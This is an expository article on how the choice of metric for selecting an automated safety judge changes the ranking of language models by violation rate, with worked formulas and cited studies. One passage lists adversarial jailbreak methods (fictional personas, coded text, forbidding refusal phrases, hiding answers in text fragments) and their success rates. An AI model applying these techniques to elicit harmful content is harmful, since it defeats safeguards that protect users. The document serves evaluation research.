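# How the metric used to choose a judge affects the ranking of AI models by violation rate

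## Measuring violation rates with an imperfect judge

A violation rate is the share of an AI model's responses that break a stated rule, such as a rule against explaining how to build a weapon. Developers, auditors and benchmark organisations use violation rates to compare language models, and often rank them from safest to least safe. People usually can't read all the responses, so a second program, the judge, classifies each one as a violation or not. Judges miss some real violations and flag some harmless responses, and both kinds of mistake affect the measured violation rates and sometimes the ranking.

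An organisation comparing models by violation rate can usually choose among several judges, such as prompted general-purpose language models, smaller classifiers trained for the task, and human reviewers. It can test each judge on responses with known correct labels and keep the one that scores best. But the common metrics for scoring judges don't always favour the same one, so the choice of metric can change which model appears safest.

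### From prompts to a ranking

The evaluators send the same set of prompts to every model and store one or more responses to each prompt. The judge reads each response, usually together with its prompt, and labels it as violating or not violating. A model's measured violation rate is the share of its responses that the judge labels as violating, and the evaluators rank the models by this rate.

AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, follows this pattern. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a set of evaluator models labels each recorded response as violating a written standard or not. MLCommons then grades each system from Poor to Excellent relative to a reference system. A system gets Poor if it produces more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, and Fair if it produces more than one and a half times as many.

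In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 9,415 Chinese-language prompts to each of four models and kept one response per prompt, for a total of 37,660 responses. They used a third label, "disputed", for the 465 responses that reviewers could not settle, and left these out of the rates. Among the rest, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 11.06% to 28.43% across the four models. Keeping one response per prompt is common, but it adds some noise. Model outputs are partly random, so a second run would not give exactly the same rates.

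Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, also took one response per prompt from each of 13 models and ranked the models by the share of unsafe responses. One of their judges gives a harm score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no. They counted a score of 4 or above as unsafe, so that judge's labels depend partly on the cutoff they chose.

In all these cases the judging is pointwise, meaning that the judge considers each response alone. Many other evaluations are pairwise, meaning that the judge sees two models' responses side by side and picks the better one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) sets pairwise judging aside because head-to-head comparisons produce balanced labels by construction, which makes plain accuracy a reasonable way to score the judge. Pointwise labels are usually unbalanced because most responses are harmless,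 and this causes much of the difficulty in choosing a judge.

### What the rankings are for

Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that developers use measured violation rates in deciding which models to release and in ablation studies, where they remove or change one ingredient of a model to see what it contributed. Independent auditors also rely on safety benchmarks when they advise on deployment, according to Khan and Hadfield-Menell. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell object that such rules seldom specify what counts as valid evidence, which leaves developers considerable freedom in choosing prompts, judges and thresholds.

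Developers also publish comparisons in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares five versions of Claude on harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The violation rate is 100% minus the share of harmless responses it reports. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), the rates were 2.91% for Mythos 5, 3.06% for Fable 5, 3.33% for Sonnet 5, 3.66% for Opus 5 and 5.33% for Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt applies, Fable 5.1 moved from last place to nearly tied for first, with a rate of 0.47% compared with 0.46% for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the new model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5.

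In this example, only 0.75 percentage points separate the first four versions in the test without a system prompt, and the gap between the first two is smaller than the margin of error on either. A small error by the grader could put two of these versions in the wrong order.

The same system card shows how a flag can be debatable. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative". In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection and then explained how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this type discouraged drug use, but the grading still flagged them for the procedural detail. Whether those flags are correct or false alarms depends on whether one reads the rule as permitting harm-reduction advice. A grader that leans towards flagging tends to miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. That trade-off is sensible for a developer looking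 for weak spots, but perhaps less so for one trying to rank models.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 responses, and careful reviewers have already established which ones break the rule. Each response falls into one of four groups. "Positive" means only that the judge flagged the response. The numbers here are invented.

| | Real violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
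| Judge flags it | 45 (true positives) | 47 (false positives) | 92 |
| Judge does not flag it | 15 (false negatives) | 893 (true negatives) | 908 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Five quantities can be read off the table:

- The true positive rate (TPR), also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of real violations that the judge flags: 45 out of 60, or 75%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags: 47 out of 940, or 5%.
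- Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge correctly leaves alone: 893 out of 940, or 95%. It always equals 1 minus the FPR.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real violations: 45 out of 92, or about 49%.
- Accuracy is the share of all responses that the judge labels correctly: 45 plus 893 out of 1,000, or 93.8%.

The true violation rate in this sample is 6%, and the measured rate is 9.2%. The judge wrongly flags only one harmless response in twenty, but its false positives slightly outnumber its true positives because there are almost 16 harmless responses for every violation. TPR, FPR and specificity each use a single column of the table, so they do not depend on the share of violations in the sample, whereas precision and accuracy use both columns and do depend on it.

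All of this assumes that the correct labels are known. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that harmfulness is not directly observable in a response and that in many cases no objective label exists. In practice, a response counts as a "real" violation if a trusted procedure that applies the written rule carefully labels it as one. Yang and colleagues, for instance, asked three strong language models for a label, accepted unanimous verdicts and sent split ones to a fourth model. Three human experts then checked a sample without seeing one another's labels: 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases where all three models had disagreed. The experts' decision replaced the models' on the responses they checked, but the trusted label for the rest is a model's verdict. Mistakes in trusted labels make good judges look worse than they are, and can make a judge that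 shares those mistakes look better than it is.

### The golden set and the benchmark

Measuring violation rates with a judge usually involves two collections of data. Collot and colleagues use "benchmark" to mean the prompts given to the models being compared. The golden set is a separate collection of prompts and responses with trusted labels, used to compare judges. Evaluators choose a judge on the golden set and then apply it to the benchmark responses, which normally have no trusted labels. Yang and colleagues are an exception, since they labelled every response and could use the same collection both to compare their four models and to test seven judges.

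Violations are usually rare in both. They are rare in benchmarks because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the models mostly do. When Yang and colleagues gave the four models 538 basic prompts without any disguise, between 0.93% and 3.35% of the responses were unsafe. They then rewrote the prompts with 21 adversarial methods, such as fictional personas, coded text and fragments that the model had to reassemble, and the range rose to between 11.68% and 30.05%. Some methods worked much better than others. Prompts that forbade the model to use refusal phrases led to 134 unsafe responses out of 2,150, about 6%, while prompts that hid a short answer in the first characters of separate pieces of text led to 976 out of 1,072, or 91%. The violation rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models, so evaluators have some control over it.

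Evaluators have limited control over the makeup of the golden set. An even split between violations and harmless responses would measure both error rates well, but Collot and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard to get. Nobody knows the labels until reviewers have done the work, so evaluators can't pick equal numbers in advance. Rare behaviour is expensive to collect. A good golden set also needs responses from several models, because a judge may treat one model's style differently from another's. Discarding harmless responses to balance the set would waste labels the evaluators had paid for, and adding extra violations would make the set less like the data the judge will work on.

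To find 100 violations, reviewers have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen responses if the violation rate is 3.35%, and almost 11,000 if it is 0.93%. With only 30 violations in the golden set, each one the judge misses lowers its measured TPR by over three percentage points, whereas an error on a harmless response barely changes the FPR because the set contains hundreds or thousands of harmless responses.

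### Scoring a ranking

To say that one judge ranks models better than another, we need a measure of how close a ranking is to the true one. Take four models with invented rates:

| Model | True violation rate | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 6.1% |
| Q | 3% | 8.4% |
| R | 5% | 7.7% |
| S | 9% | 11.5% |

Every measured rate is too high. That would be a serious problem if the evaluators wanted to know how often model P breaks the rule, but it does not by itself change the ranking. The only error in the ranking is that the judge makes Q look worse than R.

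Ranking accuracy is the share of model pairs that the measured rates put in the true order. Collot and colleagues define it by comparing signs. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the true violation rates of two models and $y_a$ and $y_b$ are their measured rates, then

$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \operatorname{sign}(x_b - x_a) = \operatorname{sign}(y_b - y_a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

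Four models make six pairs. Five are in the right order and one, Q and R, is not, so ranking accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

Kendall's tau is an older measure of agreement between two rankings and uses the same pairs. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, and averages 0 for rankings unrelated to the true one. If no two models tie, tau is twice the ranking accuracy minus 1, so a ranking that scores higher on one measure always scores higher on the other.

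That link does not hold when measured rates tie. Under the definition above, two models with different true rates and identical measured rates count as a miss, whereas the simplest version of Kendall's tau counts the pair as neither concordant nor discordant. This difference matters when violations are rare, because ties are then more likely. For example, two models that each have three flagged responses out of 500 will tie.

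Both measures also penalize a misordered pair equally whether the true rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points, although only the second mistake is likely to matter when choosing a model. Four models make only six pairs, so misordering one pair lowers ranking accuracy by about 17 percentage points. With the 78 pairs from Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13 models, it lowers accuracy by about 1.3 points.

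A swap like the one between Q and R may happen by chance, which is less likely with a larger benchmark. It may also happen because the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's, for example by wrongly flagging Q's responses more often because of their style. A larger benchmark would then only make the wrong order look more certain.

### Choosing among judges

Evaluators choosing among three candidate judges want the one with the highest ranking accuracy, but they can't compute ranking accuracy without the models' true violation rates, which they are trying to find out. They can instead use the golden set to make a table of four outcomes for each judge. From that table they can compute accuracy, precision, or a score that combines two rates: F1 (precision and TPR), balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and specificity), or Youden's J (TPR minus FPR).

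We need to know which of these scores, computed on the golden set, identifies the judge that will rank the models correctly. Accuracy is the most familiar, but it is not an obvious choice. On the 1,000 responses in the first table, a judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 94.0%, slightly better than the 93.8% of the judge that caught three quarters of the violations. Yet it would give every model a measured violation rate of zero.

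## How a judge's two error rates change the order of models

Every imperfect judge distorts the measured violation rates, and one that never flags anything is an extreme case. The size and direction of the distortion depend on the judge's TPR and FPR and on how often the model actually breaks the rule.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose a share $x$ of a model's responses break the rule. The judge flags a fraction TPR of them, which contributes $\text{TPR} \cdot x$ to the measured rate. The remaining $1 - x$ are harmless, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the measured rate $y$ that we should expect, leaving chance aside:

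$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

For the 1,000 responses in the first table, TPR was 0.75, FPR was 0.05 and $x$ was 0.06. The formula gives 0.045 + 0.047 = 0.092, which matches the 92 flags.

Collecting the terms in $x$ turns this into a straight line:

$$y = \text{FPR} + J \cdot x, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A model that never breaks the rule has a measured rate equal to the FPR, and a model that always breaks it has one equal to the TPR. If the judge makes both kinds of error, the measured rate is too high for models with few violations and too low for models with many. The errors cancel when the true violation rate is $x = \text{FPR}/(1 - J)$, which is about 17% for the judge in the table.

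### Models judged with the same error rates

Now take two models, $a$ and $b$, and assume that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both. Subtracting one line from the other removes the FPR:

$$y_b - y_a = J \cdot (x_b - x_a), \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta y = J \cdot \Delta x$$

Collot and colleagues describe such a judge as a linear filter, since it multiplies every true difference by the same constant. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, $J$ is 0.8, and three models with invented rates come out like this:

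| True violation rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

The models stay in the same order. The gaps of 5 and 10 points shrink to 4 and 8, as a $J$ of 0.8 implies. The third model breaks the rule four times as often as the first, but its measured rate is less than twice the first model's because false alarms add a similar amount to every model's rate.

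A judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of zero also has a $J$ of 0.8. It would measure the same three models at 4%, 8% and 16%, which keeps the fourfold ratio. So $J$ alone determines the gaps in percentage points, while the ratios also depend on the FPR. This affects grading schemes like AILuminate's, which compare each system with a reference by ratio. If the 5% model were the reference, the 20% model should be graded Poor, but the uncorrected rates of 14% and 26% would give it a Fair.

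If the judge has the same error rates on every model and $J$ is above zero, the expected order of the models doesn't change, even if the judge is very weak. With a TPR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.2, the three models would have expected rates of 20.5%, 21% and 22%. That is the right order, but telling the models apart would take a lot of responses.

$J$ is named after the statistician W. J. Youden. In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) sought an objective way to rate imperfect medical tests and to decide whether two tests really differ in how well they separate sick people from healthy ones. The formula is older, since Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also credits an 1884 article by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce on measuring the success of predictions. The index is relevant to ranking models because it is also the slope of the line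 relating true violation rates to measured ones.

### Three ways the order can change

It follows that a judge can put two models in the wrong order in only three ways:

1. **$J$ is below zero.** The judge flags harmless responses more often than violations, so the line slopes downwards and the whole ranking reverses.
2. **There are too few responses.** The expected rates are in the right order, but chance puts the observed rates in the wrong one. A low $J$ makes this more likely because it narrows the gaps between models.
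3. **The error rates are unequal.** The judge has a different TPR or FPR on different models' responses, so the models no longer lie on one line.

A negative $J$ is the easiest of these to fix. A program that reads the judge's "safe" as "violating" would produce one, and Collot and colleagues note that flipping the labels corrects it. A negative $J$ can also arise without a programming mistake. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that marks yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions, and two stronger models get all of those right and some others too, for true accuracies of 85% and 95%. Whenever one of these models is wrong, the judge is also wrong and marks the answer correct. Whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the answer incorrect. The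 measured accuracies are therefore 95% and 85%, which reverses the order of the models.

A judge with a $J$ of exactly zero gives every model the same expected rate, so any order it produces is due to chance.

### The condition for a reversal

With unequal error rates, each model has its own line:

$$y_a = \text{FPR}_a + J_a x_a, \qquad y_b = \text{FPR}_b + J_b x_b$$

To compare them, we can first work out what $b$'s measured rate would have been if the judge had treated its responses as it treats $a$'s, and then add the difference. This gives

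$$\Delta y = J_a \cdot \Delta x + \delta$$

$$\delta = (\text{TPR}_b - \text{TPR}_a) \cdot x_b + (\text{FPR}_b - \text{FPR}_a) \cdot (1 - x_b)$$

The first term is the gap from before, which is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. The second, $\delta$, is how much the change in error rates moves $b$'s measured rate. If $J_a$ is above zero, the order reverses when $\delta$ has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in size than $J_a$ times that gap.

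Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, uses this decomposition to compare successive versions of AI agents, and traces it to work on misclassification in epidemiology by Bross in 1954 and by Copeland and colleagues in 1977. Li points out that close pairs are the easiest to misorder, because a small true gap makes the first term small but does not make $\delta$ small.

A judge can be fairly accurate on both models and still reverse them. Here it catches violations equally well in both, but raises twice as many false alarms per harmless response on model B:

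| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 10% | 6% |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 5% | 10% |
| Judge's accuracy | 94.5% | 90% |
| Measured violation rate | 13.5% | 14.8% |

In 1,000 responses from model A, the judge flags 90 real violations and 45 harmless responses. In 1,000 from model B, it flags 54 real violations and 94 harmless responses. Model B's true violation rate is four points lower than model A's, but its measured rate is 1.3 points higher. In the formula, $J_a \cdot \Delta x$ is 0.85 × (−4), or −3.4 points, and $\delta$ is 0.94 × 5, or +4.7 points, which add up to the measured difference of +1.3.

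Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, expresses the same result in terms of signed bias, the measured rate minus the true rate. The error in a measured difference equals the difference between the two models' biases. Model A's measured rate is 3.5 points too high and model B's is 8.8 points too high. The order flips because these biases differ by 5.3 points, while the true rates differ by only four. Unequal biases don't always change the order. In the example with equal error rates, the 5% model's measured rate was nine points too high and the 20% model's was six points too high, but the order was still right.

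Unequal error rates can also exaggerate a true difference. If the two FPRs in the table were swapped, models A and B would have measured violation rates of 18% and 10.1%, a gap of almost eight points instead of four.

### Why false alarms matter more when violations are rare

In the formula for $\delta$, the gap in TPR is multiplied by the share of violations and the gap in FPR by the share of harmless responses. When violations are rare, almost all the weight falls on the FPR. This is how far a five-point gap in either one moves a model's measured rate:

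| Model's true violation rate | Effect of a 5-point TPR gap | Effect of a 5-point FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points | 4.95 points |
| 6% | 0.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 1 point | 4 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 91% | 4.55 points | 0.45 points |

If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on both models A and B, it ranks them in the right order. Raising the FPR on B to just over 8.6% reverses that order. For a change in the TPR on A alone to reverse it, the judge would have to catch fewer than 56% of A's violations.

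Social media companies face a more extreme version of this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its policies. If the true share is 0.1%, a judge with an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 90% would make the estimate 90% too high, because about half of the items it flagged would be false alarms. With no false alarms, missing a tenth of the violations would make the estimate only about 10% too low. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false alarms, subject to a limit on how many violations they may miss.

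The advice changes when violations are common. The last row of the table uses the 91% unsafe rate that Yang and colleagues recorded for one adversarial method. On such prompts, a gap in TPR would matter ten times as much as an equal gap in FPR. Evaluators who mix ordinary and adversarial prompts may need to check both rates.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the judge looks for good responses, which are common. The old version of a product gives good responses 63% of the time and the new version 65%. The judge has a TPR of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, but its TPR is three points lower on the new one. If its error rates were the same on both versions, the measured improvement would be 1.7 points. The lower TPR subtracts 1.95 points, so the new version appears 0.25 points worse. At a positive rate of 6%, the same three-point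 gap would change the result by only 0.18 points.

Because $\delta$ is a weighted average of the two gaps, it can't exceed the larger one. So if $J$ is above zero and neither error rate differs by more than three points between two models, a measured gap of more than three points has the right sign, apart from chance. This check is harder to meet when models are close. The first four Claude versions in Anthropic's test without a system prompt spanned 0.75 percentage points, so evaluators could use it to confirm the order of even the first and last only if each of the grader's error rates differed by less than 0.75 points between those two.

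### Equal accuracy does not mean equal error rates

Checking that the judge is equally accurate on every model does not rule out the problem, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They study the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour that a judge counts as successful. It is a violation rate measured on adversarial prompts.

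In one example, two systems both have a true violation rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Readers would conclude that the first system is considerably safer, although the two differ only in the errors the judge makes on their responses.

From these numbers, we can calculate that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. $J$ is therefore 0.6 on both, and balanced accuracy is also the same. But the judge flags both violating and non-violating outputs more often when they come from the second system. Equal slopes don't preserve the order of the systems if one line is higher than the other. With these error rates, the first system could have a true violation rate of up to 73% and still look safer than the second at 50%.

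Dorner and colleagues calculate how large the problem can get when we know only the judge's accuracy. A judge that is 95% accurate on a model mislabels 5% of its responses. If all of those errors are false alarms, the measured rate is five points too high, and if all are misses, it is five points too low. Two models with a true gap of up to ten points could therefore change places. In general, if the judge's accuracy on every model is $r$, the measured order is guaranteed to be correct only when the true gap exceeds $2(1 - r)$. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so accuracy alone could guarantee their order only if it exceeded 99% on each model.

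This worst case is too pessimistic when violations are rare, because a judge can't miss more violations than there are. If a model breaks the rule 3% of the time, misses can lower its measured rate by three points at most. False alarms have no such limit, so the FPR is again the main thing to check.

### Where unequal error rates come from

One documented reason a judge's error rates differ between models is the style of their responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge frequently misread as harmful. Such false positives were rare on other models. Adding a second judge would not have helped much, since both judges made the same mistake.

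An error confined to one model can be hard to see in a summary of the ranking. If false alarms made the safest of 13 models rank as the most dangerous and left the rest in order, only 12 of the 78 pairs would be wrong, and ranking accuracy would still be 85%.

A judge's error rates can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the prompt, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that these may produce more of the confused responses that common judges wrongly count as harmful. Such an attack might look effective partly because the judge mislabels these responses. They also cite evidence that measured success rates fall as models write longer responses, which may reflect judge errors that vary with length. Other evidence they cite shows that models used as judges favour their own outputs.

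All of this can happen even when the judge treats every model fairly. Li distinguishes a judge whose errors depend on which agent did the work from one whose errors depend only on the task and on whether the agent succeeded. The second kind of judge can still have different overall error rates for different agents, if one agent succeeds on tasks where success is harder to recognise.

The same could happen with violations. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant violations and 50% of subtle ones, with an FPR of 2% on every model. Model A breaks the rule in 8% of its responses, and 90% of its violations are blatant. Model B breaks the rule in 10% of its responses, but only 30% of its violations are blatant. The judge's TPR is 90.5% on Model A and 63.5% on Model B, so the measured violation rates are about 9.1% and 8.2%. Model B looks better, even though it breaks the rule more often, because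 its violations are harder to detect. A developer whose training removed blatant violations and left subtle ones would benefit from this even if it didn't intend to.

Comparisons also come out with the wrong sign in practice. Fiedler found that one model truly led by 4.8 points on biology questions but trailed by 12.7 according to a judge's raw labels.

### What a pooled golden set hides

Evaluators usually score a judge on the whole golden set, with every model's responses pooled. Crayton objects that a high pooled score does not validate a comparison of models, because the judge's error rates can still differ greatly from one model to another. The same objection applies to choosing between judges by their pooled scores.

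Suppose the golden set has 1,000 responses each from models A and B, with true violation rates of 10% and 6% as before. The first judge is the one that reversed them. The second is worse at catching violations and raises more false alarms on A, but has the same error rates on both models:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| TPR on A and B | 90% and 90% | 70% and 70% |
| FPR on A and B | 5% and 10% | 10% and 10% |
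| Pooled accuracy | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Pooled F1 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Pooled balanced accuracy | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Measured rate for A | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| Measured rate for B | 14.8% | 13.6% |

Accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy are all much higher for the first judge, but only the second ranks the models correctly. Collot and colleagues, who recommend balanced accuracy, acknowledge that their analysis assumes a judge's error rates are stable across the models being compared.

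Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, and for each attack method where that varies. In this example, this would show that the first judge's FPR doubles from A to B. But it would also divide the labels, leaving at most 100 violations per model to estimate the TPR.

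## Which metric picks the judge that ranks models best

Labelling enough responses to check a judge on every model is expensive, so evaluators often compare judges by one pooled score. Accuracy is still a common choice. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses it as the main metric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports it for yes-or-no criteria, along with Cohen's kappa and the gap between the judge's rate and the labelled rate.

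The assumption most favorable to these scores is that each judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model. Every judge with a $J$ above zero then gives the right expected order, and judges differ only in how often chance produces a wrong one. The best judge is the one least likely to give a wrong order with the number of responses the evaluators can use.

### What each metric rewards

Let $p$ be the share of violations in the golden set, and let $q$ be the share of its responses that the judge flags, so that $q = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - p)$. The usual metrics then have these formulas:

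| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | $p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{FPR})$ |
| F1 | $\dfrac{2p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p+q}$ |
| Macro-F1 | average of F1 and $\dfrac{2(1-p)(1-\text{FPR})}{2-p-q}$ |
| Cohen's kappa | $\dfrac{2p(1-p) \cdot J}{p+q-2pq}$ |
| Balanced accuracy | $\dfrac{\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR}}{2}$ |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. Macro-F1 averages it with the F1 calculated using "harmless" as the positive label. Cohen's kappa comes from research on agreement between human raters. It takes the judge's accuracy, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by labelling at random at rates $p$ and $q$, and divides by the largest value this difference could have.

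Only balanced accuracy has no $p$ in its formula. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would get these scores on golden sets with different shares of violations:

| Violations in golden set | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
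| 1% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Accuracy is constant here only because this judge's TPR equals its specificity. In general, accuracy moves towards specificity as violations get rarer. At 5% prevalence, a judge that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 95%, higher than this judge's 90%, even though its $J$ is zero and this judge's is 0.8. F1 and kappa don't have this problem, since both are zero for a judge that never flags anything. Macro-F1 also ranks that judge lower, at 0.49 compared with 0.71.

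Most real choices are between judges that catch more violations and judges that raise fewer false alarms. We can compare metrics by asking how many extra points of TPR would make up for one extra point of FPR. For small changes to the judge in the table, at 5% prevalence, the answers are:

| Metric | TPR points that offset one FPR point |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 |
| Macro-F1 | 6.8 |
| Kappa | 6.1 |
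| F1 | 5.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 |

Accuracy gives the false alarm rate 19 times as much weight as the miss rate because the golden set has 19 harmless responses for every violation. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, whatever the proportion of violations in the golden set. So when evaluators choose a metric, they are also choosing how much false alarms count relative to misses.

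### The argument for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues want a metric for choosing judges that does not change with the makeup of the golden set, does not depend on which class the evaluators call positive, and reflects performance on both classes. Their paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026.

F1 has none of these properties. It changes with prevalence, as the table shows, and it ignores true negatives, which Collot and colleagues consider disqualifying for this purpose. It also depends on which class is treated as positive. At 5% prevalence, the judge above has an F1 of 0.47 if violations are the positive class and 0.94 if harmless responses are. Macro-F1 treats the two classes symmetrically but still depends on prevalence through precision, which a few false alarms can change substantially when violations are rare.

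They object to kappa partly because it is meant to measure whether two raters are consistent with each other. They argue that correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when one set of labels is the truth. They also point out that the correction can push kappa towards zero for a judge that handles the rare class well.

TPR and specificity both have the right properties, but reporting them side by side may not settle which judge to use, because one judge may have the higher TPR and another the higher specificity. Youden's $J$ combines the two. The relation $\Delta y = J \cdot \Delta x$ justifies this combination, since a judge with a higher $J$ preserves more of the true difference between two models' violation rates. Balanced accuracy orders judges exactly as $J$ does. Collot and colleagues recommend it for reporting because it runs from 0 to 1, common software libraries include it, and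 it equals ordinary accuracy on an evenly split golden set.

They illustrate the argument with two real choices between a judge A and a judge B, each on a proprietary golden set of 1,000 responses. One choice involves safety violations and the other compliance with a response format. The higher score in each pair is in bold. We calculated the kappa values from the published counts.

| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
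|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 63 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| False positives | 133 | 69 | 20 | 0 |
| True negatives | 784 | 848 | 780 | 800 |
| False negatives | 20 | 36 | 150 | 160 |
| Prevalence | 8.3% | 8.3% | 20% | 20% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.847 | **0.895** | 0.830 | **0.840** |
| F1 | 0.452 | **0.472** | **0.370** | 0.333 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.681 | **0.707** | **0.636** | 0.621 |
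| Kappa | 0.379 | **0.416** | **0.298** | 0.286 |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.807** | 0.746 | **0.613** | 0.600 |
| $J$ | **0.614** | 0.491 | **0.225** | 0.200 |

In Case 1, balanced accuracy is the only one of the five metrics that selects judge A. In Case 2, accuracy is the only one that selects judge B. Case 2 also shows why symmetry matters, because the judge F1 selects depends on which class is positive. F1 selects judge A if violations are the positive class, but it selects judge B if harmless responses are, with scores of 0.902 for A and 0.909 for B.

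Collot and colleagues conclude that judge A is the right choice both times and that accuracy gets both wrong. But neither case includes a ranking of any models. Judge A counts as better only because its $J$ is higher, so the cases show that the metrics disagree without showing which of them is right. (The paper tests rankings directly only in a simulation.)

### The chance of putting two models in the wrong order

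A judge with a higher $J$ widens the expected gap between two models' measured violation rates. Whether this makes the correct order more likely also depends on the random variation in those rates, which the judge affects too.

Suppose the judge labels $n$ independent responses from each of two models, and the second model has a true violation rate that is higher by $\Delta x$. Their expected measured rates are $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each observed rate is a binomial proportion with variance $y(1-y)/n$, so the observed gap has a mean of $J \cdot \Delta x$ and a variance of $[y_1(1-y_1) + y_2(1-y_2)]/n$. The order is wrong when the observed gap is below zero. If $n$ is large enough for the gap to be roughly normal, then

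$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n} \cdot J \cdot \Delta x}{\sqrt{y_1(1-y_1) + y_2(1-y_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The judge appears twice in this formula, in $J$ on top and in the measured rates underneath. As long as measured rates are below 50%, a judge that flags more responses also has noisier rates.

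When the two models are close, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are nearly the same, and we can write $y$ for both. The fraction becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} \cdot \Delta x \cdot \frac{J}{\sqrt{y(1-y)}}$$

The evaluators choose $n$, and $\Delta x$ is a property of the models, so the choice of judge affects only the last factor. For models with similar violation rates, the best judge is the one with the highest $J/\sqrt{y(1-y)}$.

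This quantity is nearly a familiar one. The phi coefficient, which machine learning researchers usually call the Matthews correlation coefficient or MCC, is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true labels. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula for it that in the notation used here is

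$$\text{phi} = J \cdot \sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{y(1-y)}}$$

At a given true violation rate $x$, the numerator under the root is the same for every judge, so the judge with the highest $J/\sqrt{y(1-y)}$ also has the highest phi, provided that $x$ is the violation rate on the benchmark. Choosing by phi on the golden set can lead to a different judge if violations are more common there.

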